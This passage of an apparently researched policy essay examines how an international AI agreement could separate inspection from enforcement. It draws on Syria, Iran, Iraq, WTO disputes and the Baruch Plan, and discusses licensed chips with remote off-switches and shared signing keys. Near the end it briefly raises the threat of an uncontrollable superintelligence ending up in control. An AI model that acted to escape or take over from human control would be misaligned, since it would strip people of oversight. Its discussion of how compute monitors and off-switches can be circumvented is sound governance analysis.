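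| Douma, 7 April 2018 | 14 April 2018 | 1 March 2019 | 27 January 2023: Syrian air force |

The chlorine attacks led to a firm finding but no collective response. On 28 February 2017, Russia and China vetoed a resolution that would have imposed sanctions over the attacks, despite the Council's 2013 promise. Five weeks later, sarin killed more than eighty people in Khan Shaykhun.

This time the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian airbase within three days, without waiting for the Council or the inspectors. In October, two days before the joint team was due to blame the Syrian government, Russia vetoed an extension of the team's mandate. It vetoed extensions twice more in November, and the team closed. After the Douma attack the following April, American, British and French forces struck three sites before OPCW inspectors had reached the town.

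In both cases inspectors later blamed the government that had been struck. The strikes therefore look less arbitrary in hindsight than the invasion of Iraq, but at the time other governments had little independent evidence to distinguish the cases. The first strike also did not stop the attacks. OPCW investigators later attributed a chlorine attack in February 2018 to the Syrian air force. A penalty that depends on one president's reaction to one event is hard for a violator to predict, and this unpredictability keeps r low even if the strike is severe.

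The OPCW's members did eventually suspend some of Syria's privileges in the organisation in 2021, as Wasil notes. That was seven years after the first chlorine attack in the table.

### Iran from June 2025 to December 2026

The IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025 (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*). Iran had failed to cooperate with a long investigation into traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Western officials suspect the traces are evidence of a secret weapons programme that ended in 2003 (ABC News, *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*, 2026). The Board did not find that Iran was building a bomb, and it did not report the case to the Security Council at that point.

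Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, as Geo News' *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral* (2026) recalls, and the United States joined in before the fighting stopped on 24 June. The Board's vote did not authorise the attack and is unlikely to have caused it, since Israel had prepared the operation for months. Bombing a country's enrichment plants is so out of proportion to non-cooperation over old uranium traces that it is hard to call it a response.

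The strikes did a lot of damage to Iran's programme and to the inspectors' knowledge of it. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that they destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. But Iran has not said what became of its highly enriched uranium. The IAEA puts the stock at 440.9 kilograms, enriched to 60 per cent. The agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, has said this could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran chose to make them. Inspectors should normally check such material every month, but by December 2026 they had been unable to verify Iran's stock for almost eighteen months.

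Inspectors had also planned to visit a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the attack began, but they cancelled the visit. Seventeen months later, Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reported that the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in late June 2025 under a law passed by its parliament, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). It had begun to restrict inspections well before the war. FDD (2026), an American think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, points to gaps dating from 2021 in the agency's knowledge of centrifuge production. The strikes therefore made an existing problem much worse. In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on terms for inspectors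 to return, but Iran abandoned the agreement after UN sanctions came back into force on 28 September.

A second and longer war began on 28 February 2026, when American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and other senior officials. On 10 June the IAEA's Board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, to demand access to the bombed sites and information about the uranium (Liechtenstein, *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation*, 2026). Four days later, Iran and the United States signed a memorandum meant to end the war. Grossi was ready to send inspectors to check any final deal, but he told reporters that he would first need the Board's permission (Yonhap, *IAEA chief highlights verification role in potential US-Iran nuclear deal*, 2026). The talks stalled, and the two countries kept attacking each other.

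The Board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. That was six months into the second war and fifteen months after the Board made its finding in June 2025. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) misdates the finding to June 2026. Russia and China voted against the referral and, in a joint statement with Iran, denied that it had any legal basis, so the Council is unlikely to act. In October Grossi went to the Council to ask for immediate access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

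Iran replied in November that it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear facilities. In the quarter before the Board's November meeting, the agency inspected only one site in Iran, the undamaged Bushehr power plant. On 5 December PBS News' *Iran says war with U.S. remains volatile* (2026) described the war as still having "no end in sight".

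Iran has thus been attacked, which the Board had not asked for, and referred to the Council, which will probably not act. Iran's foreign ministry says the attacks caused what the Board calls non-compliance, while the four Western governments behind the resolution say nothing technical prevents the inspectors from returning. Without inspections, nobody can check whether Iran moved the uranium before or after the strikes. An attack on Arland's data centres could leave inspectors with the same problem, because any surviving chips might end up somewhere not recorded in the inspectors' registry.

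Brundage thinks the crisis of 2025 might not have happened if the 2015 deal had still been in place. If so, the most damaging arbitrary decision came in 2018, when the United States left the deal and restored its own sanctions even though the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits.

### Why states respond to some findings and ignore others

In these three countries, the response depended mainly on who wanted to attack the accused state and who was willing to protect it. Roberts also noted in 2001 that states rarely want to punish cheating that does not threaten them. Middle Eastern governments did little about North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian governments did little about Iraq's. An uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten everyone, which should make a coalition against it easier to form. But only governments that believe in the danger would have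 this reason to join, and some governments might privately hope to benefit from Arland's project.

An independent finding does remove one excuse for inaction, which is doubt about the accuser's evidence. Roberts reports that many of America's friends and allies considered it unreliable at gathering and sharing evidence of violations, but he adds that they also found it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to join in sanctions. Peh and Park argue in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* that detection was valuable even in North Korea. The inspectors could not stop the programme, but they exposed the violations and gave other states a legitimate basis for responding.

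Independent inspectors also make it easier to see when enforcement is arbitrary. Because Blix and ElBaradei had reported publicly, anyone could compare their results with the American case for war and with what investigators found afterwards. But this benefit comes too late for the country under attack. To prevent arbitrary enforcement, an agreement has to limit what governments may do with a finding.

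### Agreeing on the response in advance

States could write a schedule of penalties into the agreement, so that each kind of finding led to a known response. For an AI agreement, it would make sense to tie the penalty to the strength of the evidence. The table uses the invented figures from the earlier example, in which one data centre in 100 is violating the agreement and each inspection makes independent errors:

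| Inspections that flag the site | Chance that it is the violator | A possible agreed response |
|---|---|---|
| One | 15% | The site switches off its chips until a second inspection |
| Two | 77% | Members stop selling AI chips to the host state for 60 days |
| Three | 98% | Members also ban the host state's AI services until inspectors certify that the violation has ended |

The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases had a schedule of this kind. A country that exceeded its emissions target for 2008–12 would have to make up the excess in the next period, plus 30 per cent, and could not sell emission permits in the meantime. A committee applied the rules, so governments did not have to vote on each case. In 2008 it suspended Greece from emissions trading over problems with its reporting, which Greece fixed within months. Canada, which was far above its target, announced in 2011 that it would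 leave the protocol, and it left before the penalty could apply. The United States never ratified the protocol, so the penalties did not apply to it.

Governments can also keep the power to vote on each step of the schedule, as the European Union did in its rules on budget deficits. In November 2003 France and Germany both exceeded the limit, and the EU's finance ministers suspended the procedure against them. A schedule can work well against a country of Greece's size, but a larger country can usually leave or find enough votes to block it.

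Publishing penalties in advance also lets a government weigh them against the gains from cheating, and one that expects to win the race to superintelligence may decide to accept them. Automatic penalties would give governments a strong reason to influence the inspectors' finding, since it would be their last chance to affect the outcome. The IAEA's secretariat already avoids the word "non-compliance", even though its reports trigger nothing automatically. AI inspectors whose conclusion could halt a country's chip imports would face much more pressure.

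### Snapback

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a way around the Security Council veto, known as "snapback". The Council suspended its sanctions on Iran, but any party to the deal could notify it of a serious violation. The sanctions would then return unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep them suspended. Any permanent member could restore the sanctions by vetoing that resolution, and Russia and China could not use their own vetoes to prevent this.

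The United States tried to use snapback in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members did not accept that it still had that right, and almost everyone ignored Washington's announcement that the sanctions were back. Britain, France and Germany were still parties to the deal when they triggered snapback on 28 August 2025. They had good evidence, because the IAEA had reported uranium stocks more than forty times the deal's limit. They also offered to delay if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with the United States. As The American Conservative's *‘Snapback’ Sanctions Imposed on Iran* recounts, Russia and China proposed their own delay on 26 September, but they lost the vote and the sanctions returned.

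The mechanism worked as designed, but its designers had not provided for great powers refusing to recognise the result. Russia and China maintain that all UN measures against Iran ended under the deal. A panel of experts was supposed to report violations of the restored sanctions, but the Council never appointed its members because it had to do so by consensus, according to Nichols (2026) in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*. On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate, which eleven members supported. Kossaify (2026) reported in *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* that they also reject the legitimacy of the committee that oversees the sanctions and have blocked its work.

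The quarrel spread to the Council's other business. By August 2026, the Council had gone eight months without agreeing on who would lead its committees, according to *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (Massoud, 2026). *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (Massoud, 2026) reported that by October the United States was seeking a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions. Governments that accept the sanctions can enforce them at home, but Iran can still trade with two great powers if those powers ignore the sanctions.

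Snapback is also hard to reverse. A new resolution to lift the sanctions would need nine votes and no veto, so the Council could now block relief even if Iran complied. Arab News' *UN sanctions loom over US-Iran peace deal* (2026) called this an obstacle to the June memorandum, because the economic relief Iran wanted depended on a divided Council. A better rule would lift the sanctions when inspectors certified compliance, unless the Council voted to keep them.

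Snapback would be difficult to use against the United States or China, because it can only restore earlier penalties, and the Security Council has never imposed sanctions on either. The two governments could build a version of it from their own trade restrictions. The United States limits sales of advanced chips to China, and China has restricted exports of rare-earth minerals, which many American industries need. Each government could suspend its controls when it joined an AI agreement and restore them if inspectors found a violation. Either could do this without a treaty, but a treaty would add a rule about when to do it, so that the other side could predict the response and would be less likely to mistake it for a new trade war.

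### Authorised retaliation

When a member breaks its rules, the World Trade Organization (WTO) can authorise the injured country to retaliate, but has no power to punish the member. An independent panel hears the complaint. If the losing country does not change its policy within a reasonable time, the winner can ask for permission to raise tariffs against it. Permission is nearly automatic, because members can refuse it only by consensus, and the winner would have to join in refusing its own request. If the two sides disagree about the amount of retaliation, arbitrators set it to match the trade harm.

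In World Trade Organization disputes, neutral experts decide whether there is a violation and how large a response would be fair, and a state carries it out. This is close to separating verification from enforcement, and it has worked against a great power. In 2002 arbitrators allowed the European Union to impose about $4 billion a year in tariffs over an American tax break for exporters. The EU started with low tariffs in March 2004 and raised them every month, and in October Congress passed a law to repeal the tax break.

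When enforcement is left to states, a small country can win a dispute and still get nothing. Antigua and Barbuda won a World Trade Organization dispute with the United States over online gambling, and in 2007 arbitrators set the permitted retaliation at $21 million a year. Higher tariffs would have hurt Antigua's own consumers more than American exporters, so in 2013 it got permission to suspend American intellectual property rights up to that amount instead. The threat was too small to change American policy. The certification scheme would make enforcement a condition of membership, so that an injured country would not have to retaliate alone.

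A great power can also prevent judges from hearing cases. The United States blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body until, in December 2019, it had too few members to hear appeals. A panel's ruling does not take effect while an appeal is pending, so a country that loses can avoid authorised retaliation indefinitely by appealing to a body that cannot hear the case.

Even a healthy WTO system would be a poor fit for the most dangerous AI violations. Disputes take years, during which a state could finish many training runs, and the arbitrators do not compensate for harm done before the deadline to comply. Arbitrators can estimate lost exports from trade figures, but they would have no comparable data for valuing a small increase in the chance of human extinction. WTO retaliation is also restorative, in Iklé's terms, because it matches the injured country's loss rather than exceeding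 the violator's gain. Arbitration would suit slower and more measurable violations, such as a country that keeps buying AI services from a banned supplier. It could also settle disputes about excessive enforcement. For example, Arland could accept that it had broken a rule and still ask the arbitrators to shorten a chip embargo.

### Review after the fact

When there is no time for a ruling before a state responds, another body can judge the response later, and the prospect of blame or punishment can discourage abuse. On 7 June 1981 Israel bombed a research reactor near Baghdad that was under IAEA safeguards. Inspectors had found no breach there. Twelve days later the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack and said that Iraq was entitled to redress, but it imposed no penalty, and Israel paid no compensation. Historians still disagree about whether the bombing delayed an Iraqi bomb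 or pushed Iraq to pursue one in secret.

Reviews of the great powers' own conduct have had even less legal effect. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had used force unlawfully against Nicaragua, including by mining its harbours. The United States had already stopped taking part in the case, and it vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. Britain's public inquiry into its part in the Iraq war, led by John Chilcot, concluded in 2016, thirteen years after the war began, that the government had joined the invasion before exhausting the peaceful options. The inquiry had no power to impose a penalty.

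The review of Protective Actions in MIRI's draft would have the same weakness, since the United States and China could each block a judgment against itself. A review would carry more weight if the attacker already had something at stake, for example money deposited with a neutral bank, from which an arbitrator would compensate the owner of a wrongly destroyed data centre. A hundred thousand H100s at $30,000 each would cost $3 billion to replace. The United States or China could easily afford that, so the money alone would not deter either from an attack it thought necessary. But the prospect of losing the deposit might make officials ask for a second inspection when the evidence was weak.

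### The case for leaving states some discretion

Governments also have good reasons not to commit too firmly to a response in advance. Evidence of a violation is often doubtful, and a government that had promised an automatic strike might have to bomb a site that was probably compliant. Even a reliable finding may call for different responses, because an engineer's mistake and a secret government programme could exceed the limit by the same number of operations.

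Automatic responses could be most dangerous between nuclear powers. If the United States had to sabotage a Chinese data centre whenever inspectors reported a violation, and China had to retaliate, neither government could easily stop the escalation. If they were free to choose their response, they could send a private warning, offer a way out or wait, as the IAEA Board did before it reported Iran in 2006.

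Governments have sometimes chosen to conceal a violation. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson (2018) used declassified documents to study how American leaders handled evidence of nuclear violations. The leaders usually shared it to organise punishment, but they concealed it when they thought a country's progress was irreversible and that publicity would lead others to break the rules too. A similar problem could arise if Arland had already trained a forbidden model and copied it to many places. Announcing this might persuade other states that the limits had failed, but it might also be the only way to warn them, and a government that hides one violation gives its partners reason to wonder whether it is hiding others. An inspectorate that had to report every finding to all members would take this choice away from the states with the largest intelligence services.

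Doubtful evidence is a good reason to give states discretion, but governments have not always used it that way. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 despite the inspectors' doubts, and Russia and China vetoed sanctions on Syria in 2017 despite a finding that named the perpetrators. States could keep the useful part of discretion by making only the first, reversible steps automatic, such as pausing a data centre or stopping new chip deliveries. They would still decide on anything harsher, but would have to publish their reasons if they did nothing about a confirmed violation. They could not use force before a finding except in a narrowly defined emergency.

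An automatic pause would stop Arland's run while the other governments argued, so they could take longer than 29 days to decide. But a pause needs Arland's cooperation or a switch that somebody else controls. If Arland refused, the other governments would know within a day, and would again have to choose a response themselves.

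## Whether the division limits the concentration of power

An inspectorate that has to wait for governments to act is weak, but this also makes it harder to abuse. It cannot seize control of the world's AI if it has no troops and cannot impose sanctions or switch off anyone's chips. A director who wanted to shut down a law-abiding laboratory in Arland would need both a false finding and governments willing to act on it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) similarly argues that an agreement that only verifies adds little to governments' ability to abuse power, because it gives them no new means of restricting anyone.

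Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance in any decade that somebody corrupts a finding, and a 20 per cent chance that governments act on a corrupted finding. If the two failures are independent, the chance of both is 2 per cent. If the body could punish on its own authority, the risk would be the full 10 per cent. But the two failures may well have the same cause. A government that corrupts a finding about Arland probably does so because it already wants to attack Arland, so it will almost certainly act on the finding. The overall risk is then close to 10 per cent. The division therefore protects Arland much better against a rogue official than against a powerful member state.

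### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed a much stronger kind of international body. The US delegate, Bernard Baruch, presented the plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June, in a speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). An International Atomic Development Authority would own all uranium mines and enrichment plants, and governments would need its licence even for harmless atomic work. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), Baruch thought this would make verification fairly simple, because any government with its own enrichment plant would clearly be breaking the rules.

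Baruch took most of the plan from an earlier American report, but he added automatic punishment and wanted to remove the Security Council veto in atomic matters. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he said, in a passage that Evatt, Australia's external affairs minister, cabled home (*312 Evatt to Chifley and Makin*). A text of the control plan held by the National Library of New Zealand also denies governments any veto over inspections. The agency would report serious violations to the treaty's members, the General Assembly and the Security Council, and "swift and sure punishment" would follow, in the summary given by Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. States would still have carried out the penalties, but a great power could not have blocked them. The Spectator (1946) observed that such control implied an authority "to which every State must surrender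 sovereign rights".

Under the plan, a body dominated by America's friends would run the Soviet Union's uranium industry and could have the country punished, while the United States would keep its bombs until the system was working. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed instead that states ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks, as Smith (1946) reported in a telegram to Washington. The commission approved a version of the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan never took effect.

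This is good evidence that a great power will not join a system in which its rivals can condemn and punish it without its consent. The Soviet Union joined the IAEA in 1957, when the agency could only report violations to the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. But separating inspection from punishment might not have saved the Baruch Plan. The Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and Foreign Minister Molotov were not convinced that an agreement was possible or even desirable. The Soviet Union was already working on its own bomb in 1946 and had many nuclear weapons by 1957.

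### What inspectors can do without enforcing anything

An inspectorate can harm a country without falsifying anything, by inspecting it more often than others. If inspectors wrongly flag a compliant site 5 per cent of the time, as in the earlier example, a compliant country that they inspect once a year has a 5 per cent chance of a false finding that year. The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues allows up to twenty challenge inspections a year in one country. Twenty inspections would raise the chance of at least one false finding to 64 per cent (1 − 0.95²⁰), if the errors are independent. Inspectors could reduce this danger by choosing routine sites at random and by stating in each finding how often they had already inspected the country.

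The inspectors' wording matters too. Inspectors with incomplete logs could report either that they had found no evidence of a violation in Arland or that they could not rule one out. Both statements might be true, but a government that wanted an excuse to cut off Arland's chip supply would much rather quote the second.

The ability to change technical limits gives officials more power than one might expect. Suppose that a university in Arland is training a model with 5 × 10²¹ operations, about half a week's work for sixteen H100s at 8-bit precision. This is below the 10²² at which the draft requires approval, but the director-general uses the thirty-day emergency power to lower that limit to 10²¹. The run now needs an approval that it doesn't have, so under the draft, it would be presumed to be aimed at superintelligence, which is the ground for using force. Bombing a university over such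 a small run would be disproportionate, but one official would still have turned a lawful project into a suspected attempt to build superintelligence. The United States or China could veto the change, but Arland could only object to it.

Officials could also use exemptions to help one country's industry without accusing anyone else of a violation. The technical body in the MIRI draft can exempt projects that its director-general considers safe, even from the main limit of 10²⁴ operations, unless a council member objects. It also keeps the list of permitted training methods and decides which research is forbidden.

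Developers in smaller countries might also have to reveal their methods to the governments of their strongest competitors. The draft uses access logs and rules against copying to protect the training code and data they submit for approval, but the technical body has to share what it learns with the US and Chinese governments. Trager and colleagues warn that states may try to use a monitoring organisation to obtain leading laboratories' technology.

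An inspectorate has the most power when trade depends on its certificates. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that members restrict exports of the best chips to any country that an international agency has not found compliant. A country without the agency's approval would face these sanctions even if the agency never ordered them, so an official could do serious damage just by working slowly. Trager and colleagues propose a mixed board for their certifying body, partly to stop anyone from using it for unrelated political ends. States could also agree that an existing certificate stays valid until inspectors give a reason for withdrawing it.

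### Where the power to coerce goes

If an inspectorate cannot punish violators, only states can, and some have far more power to do so than others. Suppose that Belmar has a large market and a modern air force, Arland has neither, and both are bound by the same training limit. Belmar can punish Arland for breaking the limit, but Arland can do very little if Belmar breaks it, so only Arland has reason to fear enforcement.

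This inequality supports a serious objection to the division, that it hides great-power rule behind neutral findings. Suppose inspectors correctly find ten states in violation, and the great powers punish only the three they dislike. Every punishment rests on an accurate finding, but the system still serves mainly to discipline the great powers' opponents, and the accuracy of the findings makes it look fairer than it is. The inspectorate could at least make the bias visible by publishing all ten findings and what governments did about each.

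A council made up of the United States and China, as in MIRI's draft, would be a partial check. They are rivals, so they are unlikely to agree on a false case against a friend of either. But each could protect itself with its own veto, whereas Arland would be safe only as long as the two disagreed. They might often agree where their interests differed from everyone else's. For example, the draft would let them limit the world's annual production of AI chips, and any transfer of chipmaking equipment, even between members, would need the consent of both. These rules are meant to stop a state from building a chip industry and then leaving the agreement, but they would also protect the existing chip industries from new competitors.

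Scher and colleagues defend the two-member council because it reflects existing power. They have a point, since no AI agreement is likely to work without the United States and China, and a small council can change the rules faster. The council could also admit more members later. Until then, other states could join its debates only by invitation and would have no vote. Aarne and Petrie discuss a better arrangement for rules built into chips, in which a bloc of smaller states would act as a single approver alongside the great powers and could veto a change that Washington and Beijing both wanted.

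### How American intelligence used the inspectors in Iraq

Powerful states can also turn inspections to their own purposes. The best-documented case is UNSCOM, the UN commission that inspected Iraq in the 1990s. UNSCOM had no intelligence service, so it relied on governments for experts, equipment and photographs from American spy planes. Governments also lent it most of its inspectors and paid their salaries.

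Iraq often moved documents and equipment before the inspectors arrived. With help from the United States, Britain and Israel, UNSCOM responded by eavesdropping on the security units it suspected of hiding them. Those units also protected Saddam Hussein, so the recordings were useful to a government that wanted to overthrow him.

In March 1999 *The Washington Post* reported another operation, which American intelligence had hidden from UNSCOM. Over three years, American intelligence had placed agents and listening equipment in the inspection teams to intercept Iraqi military communications. Rolf Ekéus, who led UNSCOM until 1997, later said that the United States and other powerful states had tried to steer inspections to serve their own interests, including finding out where Saddam Hussein was.

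UNSCOM discovered and destroyed a great many weapons, but the United States abused the access that inspections provided, and it did not need a false finding to do so. Separating verification from enforcement gave Iraq no protection, because the United States could both exploit the inspections and act on what it learned. When it bombed Iraq with Britain in December 1998, its targets included the security forces that the inspectors had been tracking. States would be at least as tempted to abuse inspections of data centres, since a compromised monitoring device might copy a valuable AI model as well as reveal where the chips were.

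### Protecting inspectors from their own members

In December 1999, the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a commission whose inspectors were UN employees paid from Iraq's oil revenue. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but refused to give them any in return. These three changes made the inspectors more independent, though they could not prevent the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An AI inspectorate could adopt the same three changes.

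Mixed teams are a common safeguard, but UNSCOM's teams were international too. Mixing nationalities helps only if several people on the team understand the equipment well enough to notice when a colleague has tampered with it. Harack and colleagues suggest a technical equivalent for recording network traffic. The inspected state, the inspecting state and a neutral party would each supply a recording device, and all three would get an alert if the records differed, so one state could not change the record unnoticed by tampering with its own device.

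Funding can also concentrate power. If two governments provide the whole budget, as in MIRI's draft, either can cripple the inspectorate by withholding its share. If no government paid more than 10 per cent and the inspectorate kept a year's budget in reserve, threatening to stop paying would give a government much less influence.

Publishing the inspectors' methods would let outsiders check their reasoning, but it would also help cheats prepare. Harack and colleagues would let both sides examine the verification equipment but keep some of the test material secret, so those being tested would know the methods but not the specific tests.

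Arland would also need somewhere to appeal. A panel that the inspectorate neither appointed nor paid could order a second inspection by a different team within ten days, while the suspected chips stayed off. The panel would have to see the secret evidence to judge whether the finding was sound. An appeal would be of little use if a great power attacked before the panel ruled.

### Chips that report and can be switched off

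New chips could combine evidence-gathering and coercion in one device. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a design in which a security processor sits beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof case and monitors the data going in and out. It counts the chip's operations, which is the evidence inspectors want. It can also require a licence, a digitally signed permit that expires after a set time. If no new licence arrives, the chip slows down or stops.

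Another design spreads thousands of small licence checks across the chip, each controlling a circuit that the chip needs to work properly. In a third design, a chip without a valid licence runs at 1 per cent of its normal speed. A hundred thousand H100s slowed this much would do the work of a thousand, so Arland's 29 days of training would take nearly eight years.

Licences make coercion much easier. Before governments can bomb a data centre or ban a country's exports, they have to agree to act and accept the consequences. Whoever signs the licences can stop Arland's chips by not signing the next one. If the inspectorate holds the signing keys, it can act on a false finding without governments, and the main argument for the division fails. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers the objection to remote disabling mainly political, because remote disabling would give whoever controlled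 it leverage that many states would not accept.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare licensed chips to an iPhone that can be disabled remotely after a theft. But the phone's owner decides when to disable it, whereas a supplier or foreign government would decide when to disable Arland's chips. They also propose joint off-switches for rival AI powers, which would avoid control by one supplier. The holders of these switches could still stop a project without the effort and danger of an attack. This is the switches' main advantage, but also the reason to worry about who holds them.

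Chips that count operations are not ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that this on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Governments may therefore have five and a half to eight years to decide whether these chips should also have an off-switch.

### Who would hold the keys

The obvious remedy is to divide the signing keys among several parties. If *k* of *n* key-holders must sign each licence, then *n* − *k* + 1 of them can stop the chips by refusing. With five key-holders, the main choices are:

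| Signatures needed for a licence | Refusals needed to stop the chips | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | One holder can keep a violator's chips running |
| 3 | 3 | Three holders can combine against a country |
| 5 | 1 | One holder can stop everyone's chips |

No number in the table removes every danger, because a rule that makes the switch harder to abuse also makes violators easier to protect. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough to keep chips running, so all of those states would have to agree before anyone's chips stopped. If the United States and China were the only holders, each could always license its own chips, so the switch would work only against other countries.

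Fixed rules would leave less to the holders' discretion. In another of Aarne and Petrie's designs, chips would automatically enforce rules, such as refusing to train a model above a certain size unless it had passed safety checks. Every approving government would have to sign any change to the rules. Each version would expire after perhaps three months, so that nobody could keep using an old one.

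If the governments could not agree on a new version, however, all the chips would lock. A state that had secretly broken the locks on its own chips could then refuse to sign and disable everyone else's, which would give it more control over AI than any inspectorate could have. To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie would let a majority extend the old rules. They also suggest permanent guarantees that small clusters could run any program and that some programs, once approved, would stay approved. These guarantees would limit what hostile key-holders could do, but they would be hard to build into early versions.

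Dividing the keys also helps protect them from theft. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) warns that a thief with the keys could issue unlimited licences, and that destroying every copy would permanently disable the chips. It recommends backups in several places, different keys for different batches of chips, and a group of independent parties who must cooperate to use them. Engineers cannot ensure that these parties are independent, however. Five governments that rely on the same great power for their defence, for example, might all sign whatever it wanted. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no prototype of multi-party control, and nobody has settled who would choose the key-holders or what should happen if one did not respond.

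International key-sharing would not protect citizens from their own government. Aarne and Petrie also consider an arrangement in which each government would license the chips on its territory, which would give it considerable power over individual users. A government could, for example, switch off an opposition newspaper's AI without breaking any agreement with other states.

States could preserve the division by using chips that report what they do but have no off-switch. Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on such chips would probably also be more stable, because if one state cheated, the others could quickly stop restraining themselves and keep it from gaining a long lead. But a security processor that can count operations might also be able to check licences, so a later software update could add an off-switch. States would have to examine every update or rely on separate equipment,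 such as a network tap that can record traffic but cannot stop it.

### Whether unchecked AI would concentrate power more

Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, but argue that the present course is much more dangerous. They write that if a company built a superintelligence and could control it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that AI-driven surveillance could make a totalitarian regime impossible to remove. Either outcome would concentrate power far more than an inspectorate that could only report would.

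This argument holds only if somebody could control a superintelligence, and Scher and colleagues think nobody yet knows how to do that. If they are right, a race is more likely to end with AI in control than with ten people in control. That is an even stronger reason for an agreement, but it is separate from the concern about concentrated human power.

The comparison also depends on the type of agreement. Suppose unchecked development has a 20 per cent chance of leading to permanent rule by a small group, and an agreement would reduce this to 5 per cent. Judged on this risk alone, the agreement would be worth having if its own institutions added less than 15 percentage points of equally serious risk. A body that only inspected would probably add far less than that, but two governments that could switch off everyone else's chips might add more, especially if the restrictions lasted for decades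 and the officials who ran them also decided when it was safe to stop.

A government can therefore agree that an unchecked race would be worse and still object to licence keys, a two-member council or a director-general who can change the limits alone. Those who propose such powers need to show that each one prevents more danger than it creates.

Giving the inspectorate too little power is also risky. If a company were a few weeks away from a superintelligence that it could control, inspectors who could only report would have no way to stop it, and governments might not act in time. The company could then seize power, even though the division had kept the inspectorate from doing so.
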